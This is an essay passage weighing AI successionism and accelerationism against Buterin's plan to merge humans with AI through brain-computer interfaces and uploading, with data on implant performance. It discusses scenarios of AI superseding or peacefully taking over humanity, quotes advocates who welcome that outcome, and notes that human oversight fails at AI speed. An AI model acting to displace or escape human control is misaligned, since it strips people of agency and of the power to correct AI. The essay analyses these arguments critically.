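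Having no allegiance to biology is different from wanting humans gone, and people attracted to e/acc disagree about humanity's future. In *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)*, an accelerationist known online as lumpenspace told Shapira that he saw a 30 per cent chance of superintelligence superseding humanity, and that he was fine with it. Marc Andreessen, who admires the movement, expects AI to expand what people can do rather than replace them, according to the summary of *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (Malice and Andreessen, 2026). A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* liked the goal of a civilisation that uses far more energy, but thought biology might matter quite a bit. He wouldn't upload himself until he had tried synthetic neurons in a way he could reverse.

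Mother Jones found that e/acc leaves the long-term role of humans unresolved, and noted that it isn't a formal intellectual movement. Someone with "e/acc" in their profile is therefore not necessarily a successionist. Many may just want faster technology and less regulation.

### The 2026 debate between Buterin and Verdon

Buterin argued for d/acc in a debate with Verdon, who argued for e/acc, on the podcast of a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen's investment firm. The firm reposted the recording in April as a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). According to the episode notes for a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, they started with thermodynamics, then discussed open hardware, artificial life and whether to slow AI down.

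According to Coinlive, Buterin said he did not oppose artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work, but said that reaching it in eight years would be safer than in four. He considered a four-year delay worthwhile but a four-hundred-year delay unacceptable. He also said that more computing power can't speed up the kinds of progress that take account of people and their circumstances. His example was American cities where some people build advanced technology while others are homeless.

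But Buterin wondered whether humanity could choose the eight-year path. In doing so he conceded a lot to Verdon, and to Sutton, who thinks nobody can arrange such things. The remaining disagreement is partly about what the extra years are for. Buterin wants people to use them to build defences and find a place for themselves in what comes next. The extra time matters much less to someone who doesn't mind whether future minds are human.

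### Faggella's worthy successor

Dan Faggella, the market researcher who organised the New York symposium, would hand over the future only to an AI that deserved it. According to Vox, he compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch now carrying it. If AI could carry the flame much further, and have forms of bliss and moral value that people can't imagine, he thinks people should let it. He told his audience they could either tie their moral hopes to "23 chromosomes" forever or ask "the cosmic questions".

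Faggella is blunter online. In posts quoted in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, he calls "dumb apes forever" a bad ending for life on Earth and imagines a being "above man as man is above rodents". The comparison is not encouraging for humans, since such a being might treat them as people treat rodents.

But if a successor has to be "worthy," building one that isn't would be a disaster by Faggella's own values. Someone who agreed with him would have good reason to oppose a race to build superintelligence before anyone could tell whether a mind was worthy.

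### What a successor would need

Scott Alexander addresses this problem in the Astral Codex Ten post with two stories about the future. In one, robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy, make art, argue about politics and remember humans fondly. In the other, an unconscious machine, whose only goal is to make paperclips, kills everyone and turns the galaxy into them. He could accept the first future, and he expects the default outcome to be somewhere between the two.

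Alexander's main requirement is consciousness, because a universe where nobody feels anything might have no value. If all advanced information processing is conscious, advanced AI would meet this requirement. But consciousness might come with only a few kinds of thinking, and a very capable AI might not use any of them. Jezos and bayeslord answer that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would be at a thermodynamic disadvantage. To support this, they would need to show that feeling makes a mind more efficient, and the formula above doesn't include feeling.

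Alexander would also like the successors to be distinct individuals and to care about art, science and philosophy. Some of this would develop anyway, since even the paperclip machine would need physics. Music might not, because it could be an accident of how human brains developed, and an AI trained hard for one purpose might have no use for it.

Alexander wouldn't be satisfied even if an AI had all these qualities. He imagines a fleet of aliens coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are conscious individuals with hopes and dreams, and their technology is better than ours. He thinks people should defend themselves anyway, and bets that even Page would agree. He says it would be strange to call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. He would be most willing to accept an AI that replaced humanity without force.

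This seems right about killing, but AI could also take over peacefully. People might hand over one decision after another because AI was better at making them, and have fewer children because they preferred its company. None of this would have to violate anyone's rights to life or property. The objection would be that people had lost their agency, which is why Buterin worries that humans could end up like pets even under a friendly AI.

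### Value to whom?

Sigal Samuel rejects the idea of a cosmic point of view. Successionists say that a more valuable species may take humanity's place, and she asks in Vox, "But more valuable to whom?" She thinks that value has no cosmic source and that things are valuable only to someone, as humans are to humans.

This is a good reply to anyone who claims to know what the universe wants. It helps less in a conflict between humans and AIs, because conscious AIs would presumably be valuable to themselves. Samuel's point would then give each side a reason to look after its own, but no guidance on how to live together.

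She doesn't want humanity to stay as it is, either. People have always changed themselves, and farming even reshaped human jaws. She thinks Pope Leo's call to "remain profoundly human" gives too little guidance, and she wants a new humanism to help people decide which changes to accept. Her view doesn't rule out something like Buterin's merger.

### Preferring one's own species

Successionists reply that this is still favouritism. People once thought it natural to care only about their own tribe or race, and most people now think that was wrong. If a digital mind can suffer and hope as a human can, it seems arbitrary to count its interests for less because it runs on silicon. On this view, anyone who prefers humans needs to justify the preference, and appealing to shared species seems too much like appealing to shared race.

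Successionists are right that we shouldn't ignore a being's suffering just because it is made of silicon. But equal treatment wouldn't entitle AIs to replace anyone. If two groups matter equally, neither has a right to the other's home, and people can refuse to be displaced without claiming to be superior.

To get from equality to replacement, a successionist needs a further premise, such as that the best future is the one with the most total happiness. A vast population of blissful AIs could then outweigh a few billion humans. Some philosophers accept this premise, but it would also justify a happier or more fertile nation displacing a sadder one, and most people would take that as a reason to doubt it. Buterin at least tries to justify favoring humans when he calls them the universe's "brightest star", since he bases the claim on what people do and not on their DNA.

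### Why the idea spreads

Jan Kulveit thinks people adopt successionism, the belief that AI is humanity's rightful heir, because it makes them feel better. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, he describes AI developers who know the arguments that AI could be catastrophic and are speeding it up anyway. They want to see themselves as heroes. They also feel sad about becoming obsolete, dread extinction, and have learned from the last few centuries that technology usually improves life. In his view, successionism relieves all of this tension by letting them see their work as heroic and humanity's replacement as progress.

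This may well be true, but it doesn't make successionism false. A comforting belief can also be correct, as when someone accepts that a dying relative is no longer in pain because they can't bear the alternative, and the relative really isn't in pain. Kulveit says that he sets aside whether successionism is true for most of the essay. One commenter objects that a very similar essay could explain the spread of worries about AI safety. A successionist could add that evolution would have made humans fond of their own species whether or not humans deserved it.

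If, as Kulveit argues, people who build AI would find successionism attractive even if it were false, its popularity among them is little reason to believe it, although they know more about AI than most people do.

His stronger objections are in an appendix. He thinks successionists defend the modest claim that some form of succession might someday be good, then act as if they had shown that the one now coming is good. He also argues that humans are far from their limits, individually and together, and that a wiser humanity could still decide to hand over later. Extinction can't be undone, so waiting keeps that choice open. Buterin could use the same argument for merging, as long as merged humans can keep up with the AIs they are supposed to restrain.

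## Whether merged humans could keep up with AI

In the 2024 interview for 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin gave Buterin two reasons for suspecting that merging was a false hope. One was that dangerous AI with no connection to anybody's brain might well arrive within five or ten years, and that brain-computer interfaces would take longer than that to catch up.

Wiblin's other reason would apply even if the implants arrived on time. He asked Buterin to imagine designing something to fly from New York to London as fast as possible. Nobody would build it around a live bird, because a plane is so much more powerful that the bird would only slow it down. Wiblin expected the human brain to slow down a merged mind in the same way. Businesses and countries will adopt AI to keep up with their rivals, and the same rivalry would later push them to drop the slow human part. Hybrids would survive only if somebody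 could ban pure AI, which he called "a heavy lift".

### Buterin's replies

Buterin answered that intelligence is harder to specify than flight. Engineers can make progress on flight by treating it as a maths problem, even if they know almost nothing about society, but success in the human world often depends on politics. He cited the economist Robin Hanson's theory that human intelligence evolved mainly because people had to deceive one another, spot deception and signal to their allies. If so, people are already well adapted to complicated social problems. He also said that developers are, in a sense, already building the aeroplane around a bird, since they train AI on terabytes of human-made text and video.

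That last point shows that AI's designers needed humans, but not that a finished AI needs to be merged with one. Developers also depend less on human examples when a computer can check the result. The version of DeepMind's AlphaGo that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 had learned partly from human games. A year later, AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself, beat that version by 100 games to none. Developers now use similar trial and error to train language models in maths and programming.

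Go, maths and programming fit Buterin's distinction because they are easy to score, while nobody can automatically score how good a peace treaty is. But AI systems talk to enormous numbers of people and could learn from how those conversations turn out, so the human advantage in politics may not last either. People would still know best what they themselves want, which is a good reason for AI to keep consulting them, but they wouldn't need to think as fast as AI for that.

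In 2005, two amateurs working with ordinary computers won an online chess tournament in which grandmasters could use computers too. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner has little to add. Buterin accepted that something similar could happen beyond chess, and that competition might eliminate the human part of a human-AI hybrid even if it was useful at first.

### Why a faster connection isn't enough

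A made-up example shows how much a BCI could help. Suppose a decision takes a person 10 seconds of thought and 2 seconds of typing and reading. A BCI then cuts the 2 seconds to 0.02, in line with Buterin's hope that messages will take milliseconds. The gain in speed is

(10 + 2) / (10 + 0.02) ≈ 1.2.

| Who decides | Thinking | Interface | Total | Decisions per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person with a keyboard | 10 s | 2 s | 12 s | 300 |
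| Person with a BCI | 10 s | 0.02 s | 10.02 s | 359 |
| Person thinking ten times faster, with a BCI | 1 s | 0.02 s | 1.02 s | 3,529 |
| AI thinking a thousand times faster | 0.01 s | none | 0.01 s | 360,000 |

Making the interface a hundred times faster makes the person only 1.2 times faster, and even an instant connection would do no better. The AI is still about a thousand times faster than the person. A BCI might also shorten the thinking by supplying facts and suggestions, but halving it would still leave the person 500 times slower. The person could get close to the AI's 0.01 seconds only by letting the AI do nearly all the thinking and then approving the result, which would leave the person in charge in name only.

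The speed gap matters less when decisions have to wait for a slow process. If a company needs a month to test a drug, ten seconds of human thought makes no practical difference. Speed matters much more in a cyberattack, or in AI research that runs entirely on computers, where Buterin fears a small lead could grow.

To close the gap, people would have to think faster, and biology may limit how much faster they can. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, notes that mammals' brains grew several thousandfold over evolution while the timing of their rhythms barely changed. One suggested explanation is that brains have to keep time with muscles, which work at much the same speed in all mammals. Drugs or genetic changes might make people smarter, but they seem very unlikely to make neurons work a thousand times faster. Uploaded minds would be software, which could run faster on faster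 computers. So if AI becomes as fast as in the example, Buterin's roadmap depends on uploading, its last stage.

### What implants could do by late 2026

Very few people have an implanted BCI. About 120 people in China have had one for more than a month, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Brain–Computer Interface Sector Gains Momentum as 120 Patients Live With Implants*. Neuralink has worked with more than 30 participants. American regulators allowed it in November 2026 to begin a pivotal trial, a late-stage trial that can support an application to sell a device, as Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. The Chinese company StairMed may be ahead of Neuralink in numbers, having put electrodes into the brains of 42 people, according to *今年是中国脑机接口的临床应用元年* (2026) from the Shanghai news site The Paper (澎湃新闻).

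These devices are for people with paralysis and other serious conditions. In March 2026 China approved the sale of NEO, which works with a powered glove to help people with spinal injuries use their hands. By 5 December, 14 people had received it commercially. Yicai Global reports that 81.3 per cent of trial participants had significantly better arm and hand function after a year, even without the glove. The first commercial patient can now pick things up and pour water, and would like finer control of his fingers.

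Published studies of brain implants for communication show a trade-off between speed and accuracy. In *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, Willett and colleagues (2023) decoded the attempted speech of one woman with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses people, at 62 words a minute. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the software decoded about 24 per cent of her words incorrectly. In *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis*, Card and colleagues (2024) cut the errors to about 2.5 per cent for one man with ALS, but he conversed at only about 32 words a minute, compared with around 150 for healthy English speakers.

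Neuralink's users have typed at up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), which gives no error rate. The company wants to reach 140 words a minute through a trial that decodes speech. That trial has turned a patient's imagined speech into audible words in the voice they had before their illness. However, Myle notes in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* that peer-reviewed data are not yet available.

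Journalists sometimes make brain implants sound closer to merging with AI than they are. In *The Merge*, Vance writes that Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first patient, would have AI "fused right into his brain". Arbaugh's implant has changed his life by letting him move a cursor with his thoughts, but it reads from his brain and sends nothing back.

Writing to the brain is much further behind. A Spanish team led by Eduardo Fernández reported in 2021 that a blind woman with 96 electrodes in her visual cortex could make out some letters. Neuralink has put an implant in a blind cat, but its *Clinical Trials* page still lists its vision trial as upcoming. In *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* (June 2026), Shani Alexander described a stroke patient whose implant, made by the German company CorTec, stimulates his brain to help him recover movement and also lets him control a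 computer. The device both reads from and writes to the brain, but the stimulation is a treatment and doesn't send information to his brain.

Jiang doubts that anyone will ever load a physical skill into a brain like a file. A pianist's brain activity suits that pianist's hands, muscles and years of practice, so copying it into someone else wouldn't make them a pianist. He leaves open whether a device could load facts, which matter more than physical skills for keeping up with AI.

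Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, has aims much closer to Buterin's. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes its mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence to maximize human ability, agency, and experience". The company raised $252 million, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup*. Built In's *Sam Altman’s Merge Labs Receives Backing From OpenAI* reports that it plans to connect to neurons with molecules instead of electrodes. But when it launched in January 2026, it had a research programme and no results in people.

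There is a clear case for new methods because electrodes capture so little of the brain. *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026), a post by Aleph, another start-up, estimates that 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001 per cent of it. Aleph has used ultrasound to map the blood vessels of a living person's brain through the skull, and hopes to read thoughts from changes in blood flow. This method would cover more of the brain, but with a delay, because blood flow takes a second or more to respond to neurons.

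Buterin hoped BCIs would attract billions of dollars, and they have. Shani Alexander's *Investors bet on transformative BCI tech for neuro disorders* estimates that investors put in about $2 billion over two years, though AI companies spend far more. Money won't quickly make brain surgery routine. Musk has promised "high-volume" production, but a rival's chief executive said in The Debrief's *Neuralink Reaches 21 Patients as Elon Musk Continues Push* that this realistically meant hundreds of implants a year, moving towards the low thousands. Even at 50,000 a year, reaching a million people would take two decades. Tu (2026) also finds in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* that studies are small, sometimes count the same patients as each other, and follow them incompletely. A paralysed person may reasonably accept that uncertainty about safety, but a healthy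 person has much less to gain.

### Ten bits per second

The brain might limit how much better implants can help. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister surveyed activities from typing to memory contests and estimated that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Zheng and Meister counted only choices that affect the outcome of the task, so pressing the right key slightly harder adds no information.

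For typing, the rate is the number of characters per second times the information in each character. English is so predictable that a character carries only about one bit on average. A fast typist who manages 120 words a minute, at five characters a word, produces

(120 × 5 / 60) × 1 = 10 bits per second.

By the same calculation, Neuralink's 40 words a minute is about 3 bits per second, and its target of 140 is about 12. Implants can therefore still improve, but success would bring a paralysed person roughly level with everyone else. According to Jiang, Zheng and Meister half-jokingly suggest that typing through a Neuralink with a huge number of channels may be about as fast as making a phone call.

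*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) calls the estimate of 10 bits per second contested, and gives figures of about 39 bits per second for speech and 28 to 45 for reading. Some of the difference comes from how much researchers discount for predictable words. More important for merging, Jiang points out that all the measurements come from people using their bodies. Plans might form faster inside the brain than the mouth or hands can express them, and nobody has measured how much faster. But even if the estimate is ten times too low, people would only reach 100 bits per second, which is very little for a computer.

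People can steer an AI even if they communicate with it slowly. A few words can direct a great deal of work if the listener shares the speaker's background knowledge, which is how one person can run a large company. Checking the work is harder. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours reads 120,000 words, or about an eighth of what an AI would write if it produced a million words of reasoning that day. Buterin's safety argument depends on people giving feedback at each step, and they would soon have to rely on summaries or on other AIs to do that.

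Reading more of the brain to get around the limit could also weaken a person's control. Jiang notes that the brain prepares words that a person never says and actions that they then cancel. A device might therefore act on an idea the user had considered and rejected, unless it waited for the user to confirm each choice, which would make it slow.

### How far uploading has got

In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu and colleagues (2024) turned the wiring into a working simulation, which correctly predicted how some neurons respond to taste and help the fly feed. The simulation used very simple model neurons and wasn't meant to preserve what one particular fly had learned.

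A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as a fruit fly's. An upload would also need details that a wiring map leaves out, such as how strong each connection is and how it changes with experience. Without them, the result might behave like a human brain but lack the memories or character of the person who was scanned. AI could speed this research up a lot, but an AI able to do that might already be the superintelligence people were trying to keep up with.

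### Buying time

Wiblin's timing objection looks stronger now than when he made it. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that he had lowered his estimate of the chance of a terrible outcome, partly because AI seemed to have improved less between March 2023 and March 2024 than in the year before. He thought one reason might be that developers had made a one-off leap by spending vastly more on training.

That slowdown didn't last. METR, an organisation that tests AI, found in 2025 that the length of software tasks AI could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it grows more than tenfold in two years. By late 2026, AI was doing long stretches of software work and research largely by itself. By comparison, Neuralink's target of 140 words a minute is only slightly more than double the 62 reached in 2023.

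In *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin wrote that governments could slow AI down by cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment. He would first try making people legally liable for harm their AI does, and use the cut only if something stronger was needed. Each industrial-scale AI machine would contain a chip that let the machine keep running only if it received weekly signatures from three international bodies. The signatures would work for every machine or for none, so the signatories couldn't shut down their enemies' computers and keep their own running.

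This would partly answer Buterin's own objection to central control, since the three bodies could stop AI but couldn't use the system to monopolise it. Nearly every country that makes or owns advanced chips would still have to take part. Researchers might also find ways to do more with the remaining 1 to 10 per cent.

The main problem for merging is that two years isn't long. Neuralink put its first implant into Arbaugh in January 2024 and got permission for a pivotal trial almost three years later. Buterin argues that a year of emergency effort can achieve as much as a century of complacency. That might be true of vaccines or secure software, but it is harder to believe of uploading, because scientists would have to make basic discoveries and then test them on people. The cut could give people time to build defences, but a merger would probably need the much longer ban on pure AI that Wiblin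 thought unrealistic.

### What would remain human

If uploading did work, competition would continue among the uploads. Buterin himself raised this problem, citing Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, which describes an economy run by uploaded people, or "ems". An em can be copied like any other file. As long as a copy can earn more than it costs to run, somebody will make another one, and the extra workers push wages down. Even if almost every em refuses to copy itself, the few who are willing soon make up most of the population. Eventually wages barely cover the cost of computing, and ems that take time off can't afford to keep running. Buterin compared their lives to those of factory workers in the early nineteenth century.

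He feared that it could go further, and that ems would survive only by becoming less and less conscious. If consciousness comes with clever thinking, competition will preserve it, but if it uses computing power without helping the work, ems without it will be cheaper to run. Nobody knows which is true. The loss of leisure is easier to predict, because it needs only cheap copying and free competition. A limit on copying would prevent it, but someone would have to enforce the limit everywhere, and Buterin distrusts anyone with that much power. He told Wiblin that his first instinct in such a world might be to leave on a spacecraft at 99 per cent of the speed of light.

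Even a happy upload might not be the person who was scanned. Some philosophers think a person survives as long as their memories and character continue, while others think the same brain or body must continue too. Copying is a problem for the first view, because if a technician runs two uploads from one scan, both remember being the original, but they are two people and can't both be the original. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that this matters less than it seems, because the psychological connection is what people have reason to care about, even if there is no single survivor. Replacing a brain gradually, a few neurons at a time, would avoid an abrupt change but wouldn't settle the disagreement.

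Whether an upload is the same person or only a copy could be a matter of life and death for someone deciding whether to upload, but it matters less for humanity's say over the future. If the upload is only a copy, the original person has died, but their successor has their loves, loyalties and sense of right and wrong. The danger is that competition among uploads would reward editing out those traits.

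### Who would control merged people

Nielsen's worry about dependence on toolmakers would apply even if merged people kept their minds and kept up with AI. He fears that humans will end up as "techno-chattel to toolmakers, no matter how benevolent". But he admits he doesn't know why Apple, Google and Microsoft behave much better than the East German secret police did, even though the companies know far more about people.

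Part of the answer may be that people can put down their phones, though few do, whereas someone with an implant would need surgery to change supplier. Users of an artificial retina have already faced a similar problem. Its American maker, Second Sight, ran short of money and stopped supporting the device around 2020, leaving more than 350 blind people with implants that nobody would repair or update.

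Open-source designs, which Buterin wants, would help with repairs, since another company could take over. They would do less for uploads, who would need to run on somebody's computers. Whoever owned those computers could pause an upload, copy it or change what it wanted, and the upload might not be able to tell. The head of OpenAI is also a co-founder of Merge Labs, so the same few people could end up supplying both the AI and the connection to it.
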